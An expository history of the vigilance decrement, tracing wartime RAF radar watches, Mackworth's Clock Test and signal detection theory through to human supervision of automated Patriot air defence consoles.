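# The vigilance decrement, from wartime radar watches to automated air defence consoles

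## What a watchkeeper does and how detection is scored

The vigilance decrement is a fall in detections, or a rise in response time, as a person keeps watching for signals that come rarely and unpredictably. Psychologists began to study it systematically in Britain during the Second World War, when trained and well-motivated radar operators were missing submarines on their screens. Laboratory studies have since found the same decline whether the signals are seen, heard or felt. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter written with tank crews and similar teams in mind, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15.

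The question has returned with air defence systems that can now classify and engage aircraft and missiles largely by themselves while a crew watches. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) cites a count of at least 89 militaries that operate air defence systems of some kind. The work of a crew watching an automated system partly resembles the wartime radar watch.

### Two watches, eighty years apart

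In 1943 a radar operator in an RAF Coastal Command aircraft might watch a round screen six inches across. The set was an ASV ("aircraft to surface vessel") Mark III. *H2S and ASV*, a chapter of an Air Ministry radar manual, describes the picture as a map with the aircraft at the centre and its heading at the top. A line that turned once a second drew the map, and operators usually set it too dim to see. A ship or surfaced submarine returned about eleven pulses at each turn. These brightened the line into a smear, which the tube's coating kept glowing until the line came round again. Other aircraft could also leave echoes, and a rough sea cluttered the middle of the screen.

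Aircrews rarely found submarines. The monthly figures in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay*, a quantitative history of the air campaign against German submarines leaving their French ports, add up to 437 sightings by eye or radar in about 70,300 flying hours in 1943. That is one every 161 hours. Crews made one sighting every 55 hours in May, the best month, but only one every 1,000 hours in August. A radar set running continuously for 161 hours would redraw its map about 580,000 times.

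If the operator missed the echo, a submarine continued towards Allied shipping. A false alarm did little harm, because the pilot could turn aside to look and the aircraft had to fly its patrol all night in any case. A late detection was also harmful, because the U-boat could dive before the aircraft attacked. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) notes that attacks on U-boats that had been under water for 15 seconds or less were far less lethal than attacks on boats still in view.

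By contrast, an operator of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air defence missile system, watches a screen of tracks. A track is an object that the system is following, displayed with a position and a classification, such as friendly aircraft or ballistic missile. The computer has already found and classified the object, so the operator's main detection task is to notice wrong classifications. No figure like the one for the Bay of Biscay exists for how often these occur on a quiet shift, because a wrong classification that nobody notices tends to go uncounted unless it ends in disaster.

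Both kinds of error can be fatal here. An operator who fails to notice that the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile may allow fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces, as happened with Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An operator who wrongly doubts a correct classification and stops the engagement may let a real missile through. Unlike the 1943 crew, who could fly over and look, a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time to check anything.

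### The four outcomes

A watch, or vigil, is a continuous period spent monitoring for rare and unpredictable signals. A signal is whatever the observer must detect and report. The event rate is the number of items the observer inspects per minute, including both signals and the more numerous non-signals. In a typical experiment, the events are flashes of light and the signal is a flash slightly brighter than the rest. Five events a minute is a slow rate and thirty is a fast one. A radar map is not divided into separate items, so its event rate depends on what one chooses to count.

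For each event there are four possibilities.

| | Operator reports it | Operator does not report it |
|---|---|---|
| **Signal present** | Hit: calls out a U-boat's echo; challenges a wrong classification | Miss: the U-boat passes; the wrong classification stands |
| **No signal** | False alarm: sends the pilot after a patch of rough sea; challenges a correct classification | Correct rejection: rightly leaves the echo or the track alone |

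The hit rate is the share of signals that the observer reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-signals that the observer reports. Suppose an observer sees 30 items a minute for an hour, and 20 of the 1,800 items are signals. The observer reports 15 of the signals and 18 of the other 1,780 items. The hit rate is 75 per cent and the false-alarm rate is about 1 per cent, but 18 of the observer's 33 reports are wrong. Prevalence, the share of items that are signals, is so low here that even a small false-alarm rate produces more false reports than true ones.

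The same 75 per cent can also conceal a decrement. An observer who caught nine of the ten signals in the first half-hour and six of the ten in the second declined by a third, while one who caught seven and then eight did not decline. This is why Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, insists on measuring how performance changes over time instead of averaging it. A decrement is therefore hard to establish outside the laboratory. With one sighting every 161 hours, no single watch contains enough signals to compare its first half-hour with its second, so researchers must pool a great many watches.

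There is a further difficulty with real watches. A hit rate needs a count of all the signals that were there to detect. An experimenter has that count, having planted the signals. Coastal Command did not, so its operational research section, a group of scientists attached to the headquarters, estimated how thickly the bay was sown with submarines and asked how well the aircraft were doing against that. One version of the measure, the operational sweep rate, is

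sweep rate = sightings ÷ (flying hours × U-boats per square mile).

The result is a sweep rate in square miles per hour, which treats the crews as having searched that much sea perfectly and the rest not at all. With the number of U-boats in the bay taken from German records, the figures in *U-Boats in the Bay of Biscay* give a sweep rate of about 210 square miles per hour for May 1943 and about 24 for August. The German command had ordered its submarines to stay submerged as much as possible, and radar cannot find a submerged boat, so the drop is not evidence that the crews had become nine times less attentive. A fall in detections, whether over weeks or minutes, may come entirely from a change in the number of signals available to detect.

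Hits and false alarms tend to rise and fall together. An observer who reports every doubtful smear will miss few submarines but raise many false alarms, while waiting for certainty reduces both hits and false alarms. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of such decisions, therefore separates sensitivity (how well the observer can tell signals from non-signals) from the criterion (how much evidence the observer demands before reporting). The sensible criterion depends on the consequences of each kind of error. An aircraft's radar operator could report freely, but the man on the U-boat who listened for that radar had to be more cautious, because each alarm might send the boat into a crash dive, leaving its batteries uncharged and lengthening its passage.

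Response time is the time between a signal's appearance and the report of it. Researchers treat its rise as another form of the decrement. A 1958 experiment by Jenkins, described in *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review from Dalhousie University in Canada, gives this view some support. People pressed a button at occasional flashes while watching a pointer for irregular movements. Among those who had no breaks, detections of the pointer signals fell over the watch and responses to the flashes slowed. On average, people were at their best in detecting pointer signals and avoiding false reports when they were responding quickly. At a console that allows only a few seconds to intervene, a report that comes too late is a miss, so slow responses also lower the detection score.

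### Poor detection with other causes

Observers miss signals for many reasons, and the decrement accounts for only some of the misses. Detection may be low from the first minute. The Dalhousie review reproduces three detection curves from different laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. One group began near 85 per cent and fell to about 75. The other two began at roughly 67 and 72 per cent and ended slightly above 50. All three declined, but the best group was still detecting more at the end of its watch than the other two had at the start. In experiments by Adams and his colleagues, reviewed in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, but missed many signals throughout.

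A low level of detection often has a cause that rest breaks would not fix. Coastal Command's 502 Squadron was the only squadron properly trained for night work over the Bay of Biscay, but its results were disappointing. When the scientists compared the average ranges at which squadrons picked up targets, they found that 502's radar installation performed considerably worse than any other. The Air Ministry history records that the command withdrew the squadron from the front line within six weeks to re-equip it.

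Lost sleep is easy to mistake for the decrement, because both produce slow responses and lapses, short periods in which the observer is not processing the display. The usual laboratory test for sleep loss is the psychomotor vigilance task, in which a timer starts without warning and the person stops it as fast as possible. Researchers commonly count the responses that take half a second or more. The test usually lasts ten minutes or less, and *The vigilance decrement* cites work in which even a three-minute version detected the effects of a short night. A tired operator can therefore be impaired almost from the start of the watch, whereas a rested one typically starts well and declines. Lost sleep also makes the decline faster. Telling the two effects apart requires comparing rested and tired people at the beginning of the watch as well as at the end.

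Overload, nearly the opposite condition, occurs when more targets arrive at once than the operator can deal with in time. It is one of the main reasons armies automated air defence. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, explain that building decision logic into Patriot let its operators handle more threats and sped up engagements. A crew can go from hours without a target to a screen full of missiles in moments, and an error at that point may be due more to the number of targets than to the hours before.

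Overload and the vigilance decrement are not always easy to separate. In vigilance experiments with a high event rate, observers stay busy even though signals are rare, and the decrement is steeper. When Jerison (1963) asked people to monitor three displays at once, performance fell from the first signal onward, which looks like overload and decrement together. Adams's many-source displays produced almost no decline, and nobody has fully reconciled the two results. The useful facts about a real incident are how long the operator had been on watch, how long they had been awake, and how many tracks were on the screen.

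### How a console divides the work

In manual operation, people do everything. The gun crews of early air defence found aircraft by eye and ear and fired on whatever threatened them. Radar later gave them range and direction. In semi-automatic operation, the computer follows and assesses tracks, proposes an engagement, and fires only if the operator approves. In automatic operation, the computer engages every track that meets its rules unless the operator stops it.

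The psychologist John Hawley and colleagues reprint a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan that runs from no computer assistance to a computer that ignores the operator. On the fifth step the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and on the sixth it gives the operator a limited time to veto. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond closely to these two steps. The difference between them is larger than the numbering implies, because an operator whose attention lapses withholds a shot in semi-automatic mode but lets one go in automatic mode. Hawley, who first encountered Patriot in the late 1970s, made a similar distinction in writing for CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank. He regarded the semi-automatic mode as a modest advance on the older Hawk system, with the operator still very much in the loop, and the automatic mode as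 a significant jump in capability.

Crews can change mode during a watch, for instance by switching to automatic when ballistic missiles appear. Patriot also has a separate setting for identification, which can be automatic or manual. A crew may therefore approve every shot by hand while the computer classifies each track, and the approval is then only as good as the operator's check on that classification.

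That check is a different perceptual task from the one in the 1943 aircraft. Sheridan calls it supervisory control, in which a computer runs the process and a person monitors it and steps in when needed. The wartime operator could miss a submarine because its echo could be faint, brief and easily lost in the clutter. A wrong classification by the computer is clearly visible but looks the same as a correct one. To detect the error, the operator has to compare the classification with other evidence, such as the track's speed, height and course, or what friendly aircraft are supposed to be doing nearby. Bode and Watts therefore argue that operators need to understand the situation, how the system reaches its decisions and where it is known to go wrong, including in track classification, and that they need to be able to question the machine.

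Some experimental findings carry over to this task better than others. Making signals brighter, or leaving them in view for up to about four seconds, reliably improves detection in laboratory vigils, and would have helped operators detect a weak echo. It does little for an operator looking for a misclassified track, because the correctly classified tracks would be just as bright and stay on the screen just as long.

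## Wartime radar watches and the Clock Test, 1943–1950

### Coastal Command's trouble with radar

U-boats had a short route from the occupied French ports to the Atlantic convoys, but it crossed the Bay of Biscay, a well-defined stretch of sea that aircraft could search. They had to surface during the crossing to charge their batteries, but they could do all of their charging at night, so day patrols alone would have achieved little. At night, aircrews lit up submarines with flares or with the Leigh Light, an airborne searchlight that by mid-1942 allowed Coastal Command to patrol around the clock. The crew first had to find the submarine by radar, so a night attack began with one person noticing an echo.

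Coastal Command had been disappointed with its radar since about mid-1941 because the sets produced so few contacts with U-boats. Its operational research section found several causes that had nothing to do with the operators' attention. One was the height at which crews flew. Theory and early trials indicated that a set's range grew with the square root of the aircraft's height, so the staff favoured flying high. According to the Air Ministry history, the section checked this against operational results and found that above 500 to 1,000 feet the range grew much more slowly than expected, while the sea clutter kept spreading roughly as the square root of the height. With the Mark II set, crews gained little or nothing by searching from above 2,000 feet, and in rough seas they did better lower still.

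The U-boats were also hard to surprise. Of those that aircraft sighted up to May 1941, nearly 40 per cent were already diving when the aircrew first saw them, and another 20 per cent were under water with only the periscope showing. In those cases, at least, the submarine had seen the aircraft first. From the autumn of 1942 U-boats also carried a receiver that picked up the Mark II radar, which gave them warning in the dark. If a submarine dived before its echo reached the screen, the lost opportunity was not the radar operator's error.

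The Air Ministry history lists operators who noticed an echo late, or never noticed it, among the causes of the radar's reduced efficiency. On operations, crews picked up surfaced U-boats at only about 40 per cent of the range they achieved in trials, which the history attributes to the harder task for both operators and sets. Unlike most operators on patrol, an operator in a trial had good reason to expect a target. The section also found that aircraft with large crews picked up more targets than aircraft with small ones. A large crew can share the radar watch, though it may have other advantages too.

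*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a suspicion from the field, later confirmed in the laboratory, that operators missed more echoes as a watch went on. The chapter gives no count of echoes missed on the patrols.

### How long should an operator watch?

Early in 1944 the operational research section found a way to test the suspicion without knowing how many submarines the operators had missed. It sorted crews' reported contacts by how long the operator had been on watch at the time. Many watches ended early, so a simple count would have shown fewer contacts late in a watch even if operators never tired. The section therefore compared the number of contacts at each stage of a watch with the number of watches that lasted that long.

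If 100 watches reach their fifteenth minute and 50 reach their seventieth, operators who perform equally well throughout should make half as many contacts in the seventieth minute as in the fifteenth. If they make only a quarter as many, those still on watch are finding targets at half the earlier rate. The method assumes only that targets are as likely to appear late in a watch as early, so it doesn't require a count of missed targets.

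The section applied this separately to contacts with U-boats and with other aircraft. Efficiency rose to a peak after about a quarter of an hour, fell off rapidly, and stayed low after about 40 minutes. The Air Ministry history gives the shape of the curve but no percentages, so we cannot tell from it whether an operator at 50 minutes found four-fifths as many contacts as one at 15 minutes, or only a third as many.

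This is the best evidence of a decrement on real wartime patrols, but nobody assigned watch lengths at random. The longest watches probably took place in aircraft with few people able to relieve the operator, and small crews picked up fewer targets. The late part of the curve would then come mostly from crews that found less from the start, and efficiency would appear to fall even if no operator had got worse. Small crews may also have found less because their operators watched for longer, in which case the crew-size result is a second sign of the same decline. Comparing the first and last parts of the same long watches would have helped to separate these explanations.

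The initial rise is harder to explain, because laboratory observers typically start at their best. An operator taking over a screen in mid-flight may have needed some minutes for his eyes to adjust, or to learn what that night's clutter looked like, but this is conjecture.

A contact, moreover, was not always a submarine. Some echoes vanished as the aircraft approached, and they might have come from a diving U-boat, another aircraft or even fish. The section worked out how many of these were real by comparing periods with many U-boats at sea and periods with few. Its formula was

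K = aE/1,000 + b,

where K is the number of contacts per 1,000 flying hours, counting both sightings and disappearing echoes. E is the number of surfaced U-boats per million square miles, a is the area in square miles that the radar effectively searched in an hour, and b is the number of contacts per 1,000 hours that had nothing to do with U-boats. Real contacts should rise and fall with the number of U-boats, whereas false ones should depend only on the hours flown. If a is 200, E is 100 and b is 10, crews will report 30 contacts in 1,000 hours, of which 20 are U-boats. By plotting K against E for each type of set, the section could read a from the slope of the line and b from the point where the line met the axis.

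The same problem affects the curve of contacts against time on watch. If operators reported fewer doubtful smears as a watch went on, the number of contacts would fall even if they still found submarines at the same rate. The section corrected for false contacts when it estimated how well a radar set searched. The Air Ministry history mentions no such correction in the study of watch length.

The Cambridge psychologists Kenneth Craik and Norman Mackworth were working on the same question, and in 1943 they sent Coastal Command an unpublished report, "Preliminary notes on the optimum length of ASV Mark III watch". Early in 1944 Craik, an experimental psychologist with a strong interest in engineering, became the first director of the Medical Research Council's new applied psychology unit at Cambridge. The unit then had eleven research staff, of whom six were graduates in psychology, four in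 medicine and one in physiology, according to *Notes on the work of the Medical Research Council Applied Psychology Unit*, a history by its modern successor, the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit. Craik already saw the studies of long watches as a guide to the best working periods in industry. He died in a road accident in 1945, and Mackworth continued the work.

The MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report* (1946) notes that the great majority of the detailed wartime accounts existed only as unpublished reports, and according to the later history, much of the detail of the defence work no longer survives. The conclusion is better documented. The Air Ministry history records that the operational research section and the Cambridge scientists independently decided that a radar watch should never last longer than half an hour. The Cambridge scientists most likely first gave this advice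 in the 1943 report.

Coastal Command accepted the evidence but did not fully follow the recommendation. It introduced a drill for changing operators every 45 minutes, whereas watches had previously averaged well over an hour. By the section's curve, an operator at 45 minutes had already been at the low level for about five minutes, so the drill removed most, but not all, of the period of poor performance. A Coastal Command anti-submarine tactical instruction made the captain of the aircraft responsible for arranging the changes. It required a trained wireless operator/air gunner to keep a continuous watch on the Mark III and later sets by day and night, with a rota for relieving him.

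The Air Ministry history does not report whether contacts increased after the change. A before-and-after comparison would have been difficult to interpret because the Schnorkel, a breathing tube that let a U-boat charge its batteries under water, came into service early in 1944. Radar picked up this small target at about a third of the range of a surfaced boat, and hardly at all in moderate or rough seas, so a fall in contacts that year might have had little to do with how often operators changed places.

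I. H. Anderson's *Radar operator fatigue* (1944), a report for the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, dealt with the repetition of operating periods as well as their length. Repetition mattered in practice to Coastal Command too, because an operator relieved after 45 minutes of a long patrol would be back at the screen later in the same flight. Coastal Command based its new drill on the two British investigations, which had concentrated on how long a single watch should last.

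### The Clock Test

Mackworth could not determine from patrol records why performance fell, or even calculate a miss rate, so he needed a task in which he knew when every signal occurred. He could build on earlier work, including a 1932 study of factory inspection by S. Wyatt and J. N. Langdon and a 1943 Admiralty report by R. W. Ditchburn on ships' look-outs. He devised the Clock Test, which he described in an unpublished 1944 report and a 1948 journal article, "The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search". His 156-page monograph, *Researches on the measurement of human performance* (1950), gives a fuller account.

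The participant faced a plain white surface, with no numbers or marks, and a six-inch pointer that moved round it like the hand of a clock. The pointer moved one equal step every second, but occasionally it moved two steps at once. This double jump was the signal the participant had to report. Millisecond's *Mackworth Clock Vigilance Test* describes a computer version that closely follows the original. It divides the circle into 100 positions, so an ordinary step turns the pointer through 3.6 degrees and a double jump turns it through 7.2. A double jump is easy to see if one is looking, but it is over at once and leaves no trace.

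Mackworth placed 12 double jumps within 20 minutes, at irregular intervals of 45 seconds to five minutes, and left a ten-minute gap before the series began again. Shalev gives the rate as 12 in 20 minutes, while Millisecond and Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* give about 12 in half an hour; both figures fit this schedule. In a two-hour session, the pointer made about 7,200 movements, of which only the 48 double jumps, fewer than one in a hundred, called for a response.

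Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour rest between them. Other groups watched for two hours with something extra to attend to.

The Clock Test, which *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls a simulated radar display, resembled radar only in part. It reproduced the long wait, the monotony and the uncertainty about when the next signal would come. But its signals were far more frequent than submarines. A participant was shown 24 an hour, whereas on patrol, according to the Air Ministry history, the outcome of several hundred hours of flying could depend on a single sighting and attack. A participant who looked away from the clock for two seconds could also miss a signal altogether. The radar picture renewed itself every second, so an operator who looked away for ten seconds might still find the echo there, but would warn the pilot later.

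Mackworth's monograph therefore adds a test with a simulated radar screen and another in which people listened for sounds. *The vigilance decrement* reports that performance declined after the first half-hour with both visual and auditory targets. People can miss a flash or a jump because their eyes have wandered or become tired, but a sound reaches the ears wherever they are looking. Since performance also declined in the listening test, problems with the eyes could not be the only cause.

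### The size of the fall

Mackworth reported the following percentages of signals missed by people who watched the clock for two hours without a break, rounded here to the nearest per cent. The right-hand column gives the equivalent number missed by an average participant out of the 12 signals in each half-hour.

| Half-hour | Signals missed | Misses out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 16% | 1.9 |
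| Second | 26% | 3.1 |
| Third | 27% | 3.2 |
| Fourth | 28% | 3.4 |

Shalev writes that performance declined drastically after the first half-hour. *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the decline at about 10 per cent, with a more gradual fall afterwards. Both describe the same small set of numbers. Detections fell from 84 per cent to 74, a drop of ten percentage points, or about 12 per cent of the starting level. Over the same interval misses rose by more than 60 per cent, which for an average participant meant slightly more than one additional missed signal in half an hour. Whether that counts as drastic depends on the consequences of a miss, and for Coastal Command one missed signal could mean missing the only submarine in weeks of flying.

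These numbers are probably the origin of the common claim that a watchkeeper's detections fall by 10 to 15 per cent after half an hour. The drop was 10 points from the first half-hour to the second, and 12 points, or about 14 per cent of the starting level, from the first to the last. The range comes from laboratory tests in which people watched a pointer, although some accounts say the RAF measured it on anti-submarine patrols. The 1944 patrol analysis produced a similar curve, but the official history gives no such percentage for it.

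The patrol and laboratory curves do not match closely enough for one to be used in place of the other. On patrol, efficiency rose for a quarter of an hour before it fell, and it reached its low level at around 40 minutes. In the laboratory, performance was best in the first of the four half-hours. However, Mackworth's scores each cover half an hour, so a brief rise and fall within the first half-hour would not show.

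Mackworth's Clock Test data are compatible with a decline that starts within minutes, because an average for the first half-hour cannot show when within it the decline began. If detections had started at 94 per cent and fallen steadily to 74 by the thirtieth minute, the average would still have been 84. The later experiments that found half of the loss in the first quarter of an hour therefore do not contradict his results. His scores do rule out a steady decline over the whole two hours, since detections fell by 10 percentage points by the second half-hour and by only two more in the remaining hour.

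As the session went on, participants also took longer to report the double jumps they noticed. On a patrol, where a U-boat could disappear within a minute, such delays would have been harmful even if the operator missed no signals.

### Rests, messages and benzedrine

Mackworth next tried to prevent the decline, and the simplest remedy was rest. People who watched for half an hour, rested for half an hour and then watched again performed as well in their second spell as in their first, which Shalev calls a full recovery. The half-hour limit that Cambridge recommended to Coastal Command amounts to the same arrangement, with two operators relieving each other, but it keeps each of them away from the screen half the time. The experiment used only one length of rest, so Mackworth could not tell from it whether ten minutes or one minute would have worked as well.

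In another condition, participants watched the clock for two hours while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder, and detections then rose sharply. Overall, though, waiting for the call made this group perform worse than people who only watched the clock.

Mackworth's other results are evidence against the idea that encouragement works. *The vigilance decrement* reports that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In one version described by Shalev, participants also had a second board, on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them beforehand to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals. Their performance did not change, even though they had more reason to concentrate than the telephone group did.

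One difference is that the telephone message interrupted the watch from outside, while participants had to remember the warning about the danger zone and act on it themselves. This may be why *The vigilance decrement* classes the call with the half-hour break, as a "salient interruption". The experiment could not fully separate the effect of the interruption from that of the encouragement, since one call delivered both. A neutral call, or an encouraging message not given by telephone, would have been a useful comparison.

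Feedback during the session also reduced or eliminated the decline in participants' performance, but it was harder to give on a real watch. Mackworth could identify both correct reports and misses because he had set the signals himself. An aircraft captain could tell an operator that an echo had turned out to be a fishing boat, but he could not tell him about a submarine that nobody had noticed. Giving feedback on such misses would require planting artificial signals among the real ones.

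The last remedy was benzedrine, a brand of amphetamine, which improved performance in the short term. Mackworth and his colleague D. Russell Davis ran trials of benzedrine and related stimulants for all three armed services. According to the MRC Applied Psychology Unit, these trials established the limits of the drugs' usefulness, and the services accepted practical rules for giving them. Of Mackworth's remedies, only the stimulants and the shorter watches are known to have led to wartime rules, while the effects of feedback and of the telephone call remained laboratory findings. Later researchers retested most of these remedies, with less uniform results.

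### Mackworth's explanation

Mackworth explained the decline with ideas from research on conditioning, then the dominant approach to learning. In Ivan Pavlov's experiments, a dog that repeatedly heard a sound before receiving food came to salivate at the sound alone. If the sound then kept coming without food, the response faded, a process called extinction. Pavlov thought that an active process, internal inhibition, was building up and suppressing the response, rather than that the dog had forgotten it. He reasoned this from the fact that the response came back by itself after a rest, and could also come back suddenly if something unexpected, such as an unfamiliar noise, disturbed the animal.

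Mackworth applied this account of conditioning to the watch. During practice, participants learned to respond to a double jump while the experimenter confirmed when one had occurred. This confirmation served the same role as food in a conditioning experiment. The confirmations stopped when the main session began. Participants kept responding to double jumps without confirmation, so, in Mackworth's account, inhibition accumulated and the response weakened.

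The theory fits the remedies well. A half-hour rest lets the inhibition dissipate, so the response recovers. The telephone call acts like the unfamiliar noise and removes the inhibition for a time. Feedback restores the missing reinforcement and so prevents extinction. The theory can also explain why the danger-zone warning failed, because being told in advance to pay attention neither reinforces the response nor disturbs the participant when the moment arrives. Few later theories have explained so many of Mackworth's results with a single mechanism.

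The level at which performance settled is harder to explain by conditioning. A conditioned response that is never reinforced should eventually fade almost to nothing, but Mackworth's participants were still detecting 72 per cent of the signals in their fourth half-hour and were hardly getting any worse. Something must have been sustaining the response. Participants knew the task and could tell a double jump from a single one without being told, so perhaps each detection served as its own confirmation. But then it is unclear why the response weakened at all. Mackworth also drew on research into preparatory set, a state of readiness for an expected event. This could explain why people kept responding, but it adds a second process to the theory.

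On this account, performance should decline faster when signals are more frequent, because every double jump without a confirmation is another step towards extinction. Later experiments, reviewed in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, found that people detect a larger share of signals, and detect them faster, when signals are more frequent. These findings weigh against the idea that unconfirmed signals impair detection, though they do not directly refute it, because they concern the overall level of detection rather than its rate of decline.

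In a 1962 review quoted in *The vigilance decrement*, Frankmann and Adams objected that theories of this kind suffered from "a casualness of formulation" that made decisive tests difficult. Mackworth's theory did not specify how much inhibition each unconfirmed signal produced, or how quickly a rest removed it, so it could explain a decline of almost any size after the fact.

It also left open what had weakened. Extinction is a change in responding. A dog that no longer salivates at a sound can presumably still hear it. A participant who no longer reports a double jump may have failed to see it, or may have seen something and not reported it. Mackworth's analysis of the Clock Test relied on the percentage of signals missed, which does not distinguish between these two cases.

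## Whether observers see less or report less, 1955–1995

### Expecting fewer signals, or not looking

In 1955 the psychologist James Deese proposed that people on watch learn how often signals come and adjust their expectations to match. *The vigilance decrement* quotes his description of the observer as "continuously performing a kind of averaging of previous input" to predict what the display will do next. Someone who has just practised with frequent signals expects them to be frequent on the watch too. When few arrive, the person expects fewer and is less ready for the next one.

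This idea, known as expectancy, is hard to test because more frequent signals also give people more to look at, which alone might keep them alert. The MRC Applied Psychology Unit's *Progress Report 1964-1970* describes two ways round the problem. In 1961 the unit's W. P. Colquhoun added non-signals in proportion to the signals and found that efficiency could stay the same. Later experimenters varied only the signal rate in earlier training sessions. People trained with frequent signals later detected more of them, but also raised more false alarms. The unit concluded that training at the wrong signal rate often explains what looks like fatigue during a watch, but that part of the decline remains even so.

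In their 1963 review of the field, Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett began one step earlier, with the observer's decision whether to attend to the display at all. To see a flash, a person has to turn the head and eyes towards it, converge the eyes and focus them. An observer who stops doing this has no evidence to weigh. Listeners do not have to point their head or eyes at a signal, yet their detections decline too, so the account must also include attention that drifts without any such movement.

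Observers who stop attending report nothing, so their hits and false alarms both fall. Both also fall when observers are attending but have become reluctant to report. In a third case, observers are looking and willing to report but have become worse at telling signals from non-signals. Observers miss signals in all three cases, so the number of misses cannot distinguish between them. Researchers also needed to count false alarms, and to decide what a false alarm was.

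### Guesses or half-seen signals

Donald Broadbent, who followed Norman Mackworth as director of the Cambridge unit, admitted at a 1961 symposium that most vigilance studies, his own included, had paid little attention to false alarms. He had trusted a "guessing correction". It assumes that an observer either perceives a signal or does not, and that a false alarm is a guess made when there was nothing to perceive. If the observer perceives a share p of the signals and guesses on a share F of the remaining items, the hit rate is

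H = p + (1 − p)F.

When false alarms are rare, the correction hardly changes the score, so experimenters could ignore them with a clear conscience.

Broadbent had come to doubt this because Colquhoun, and separately the Royal Navy, had found that false alarms rose and fell with detections. Suppose an observer catches 72 per cent of signals and reports 0.8 per cent of non-signals. If all the false alarms are guesses, the observer can raise the hit rate to 84 per cent only by guessing on 43 per cent of the items where they perceived nothing. If the observer has instead been leaving half-seen things unreported, a slightly looser standard for reporting might be enough.

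Broadbent and his colleague Margaret Gregory tested this by asking people how confident they were in their reports. They then plotted hits against false alarms, first for the confident reports alone and then with the doubtful ones included. If the guessing account were right, the points would lie on a straight line. Instead they lay on a curve, with hits rising steeply at first for a small increase in false alarms. They concluded that people often have partial evidence of a signal, which they may or may not report.

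### Signal detection theory

The theory that predicted the curve came from Wilson Tanner and John Swets, who applied it to human perception in 1954. In its *Progress Report 1954-1960*, the Cambridge unit expected mathematical theories of risky decisions like this one to become more important in explaining how people pick out stimuli.

According to the theory, every item gives the observer some evidence that it is a signal. The amount varies, even between physically identical items. Galanter (1978), in *Applications of Two-Parameter Decision Theories in Psychology*, sets out the simplest version, in which the evidence from non-signals and the evidence from signals follow bell curves of the same width, with the signal curve centred higher. The curves overlap, so a non-signal can sometimes give more evidence than a signal. The observer chooses a cut-off and reports every item above it. The share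 of the signal curve above the cut-off is the hit rate, and the share of the non-signal curve above it is the false-alarm rate.

Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but an experimenter can work back to them from the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

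c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the curve's area below it. Half the area lies below the mean, so z(0.5) is 0. Similarly, z(0.84) is about 0.99 and z(0.02) is about −2.05.

If an observer has 84 per cent hits and 2 per cent false alarms, the cut-off for reporting a signal lies 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the non-signal curve, because only 2 per cent of non-signals exceed it. It lies 0.99 standard deviations below the centre of the signal curve, because 84 per cent of signals exceed it. The distance between the two centres, d′, is therefore about 3.0. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the midpoint between the centres, here about 0.53. When c is zero, the observer favours neither answer, and when it is positive, the observer leans towards not reporting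 a signal.

The next table shows this observer's hit and false-alarm rates at the start and end of a watch. The hit rates are those of Norman Mackworth's participants in the first and last half-hours of his clock test, and the false-alarm rates are invented.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2% | 3.0 | 0.53 |
| End, if the observer demands more evidence | 72% | 0.8% | 3.0 | 0.91 |
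| End, if signals have become harder to distinguish | 72% | 2% | 2.6 | 0.74 |
| End, if the observer ignores one item in seven | 72% | 1.7% | 2.7 | 0.77 |

Suppose an observer's hit rate falls by the same amount in two watches, and false alarms start at 2 per cent in both. In the first watch, false alarms fall to 0.8 per cent. The observer can still tell signals from non-signals as well as before, but has become stricter about reporting them. In the second, false alarms stay at 2 per cent, which means that sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from non-signals, has dropped.

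c also rises when only sensitivity has dropped, so a rise in c alone does not prove that an observer has become more reluctant to report signals. The observer's cut-off still lies 2.05 standard deviations above the centre of the non-signal curve, but the signal curve has moved closer, shifting the midpoint from which c is measured. Galanter avoids the problem by measuring the cut-off from the non-signal curve.

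The last row represents Jerison and Pickett's inattentive observer. Ignoring one item in seven reduces both hits and false alarms by a seventh. The formulas then give a lower d′ and a higher c, although neither changed while the observer was looking. *The vigilance decrement* likewise notes that periods without any responses are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity.

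Many of the older studies express the criterion as β ("beta"), the height of the signal curve at the cut-off divided by the height of the non-signal curve there. In the example, β is about 5 at the start of the watch, so the observer reports an item when the evidence is at least five times as likely to come from a signal as from a non-signal. If the observer then demands more evidence, as in the table's second row, β rises to about 15.

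Even specialists took time to get used to this way of thinking. At the 1961 symposium, one participant described people who made more detections and fewer false alarms after a day's practice, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. Broadbent told him this was wrong and explained at the blackboard that a stricter criterion would have reduced their detections too, so they must have become better at telling signals from non-signals.

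### What moves the criterion

Rewards and fines can shift the criterion without any change in the signal. Galanter gives example pay-off tables for a listener who must say whether a faint sound was present. When a hit earns a dollar and a false alarm costs very little, the listener does well to say "yes" often. When a hit earns ten cents and a false alarm costs a dollar, saying "yes" is risky. In experiments that Galanter and Holman published in 1967, changing the pay-offs moved people along a single curve of hits plotted against false alarms, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC). A loss of sensitivity would have moved them to a lower curve.

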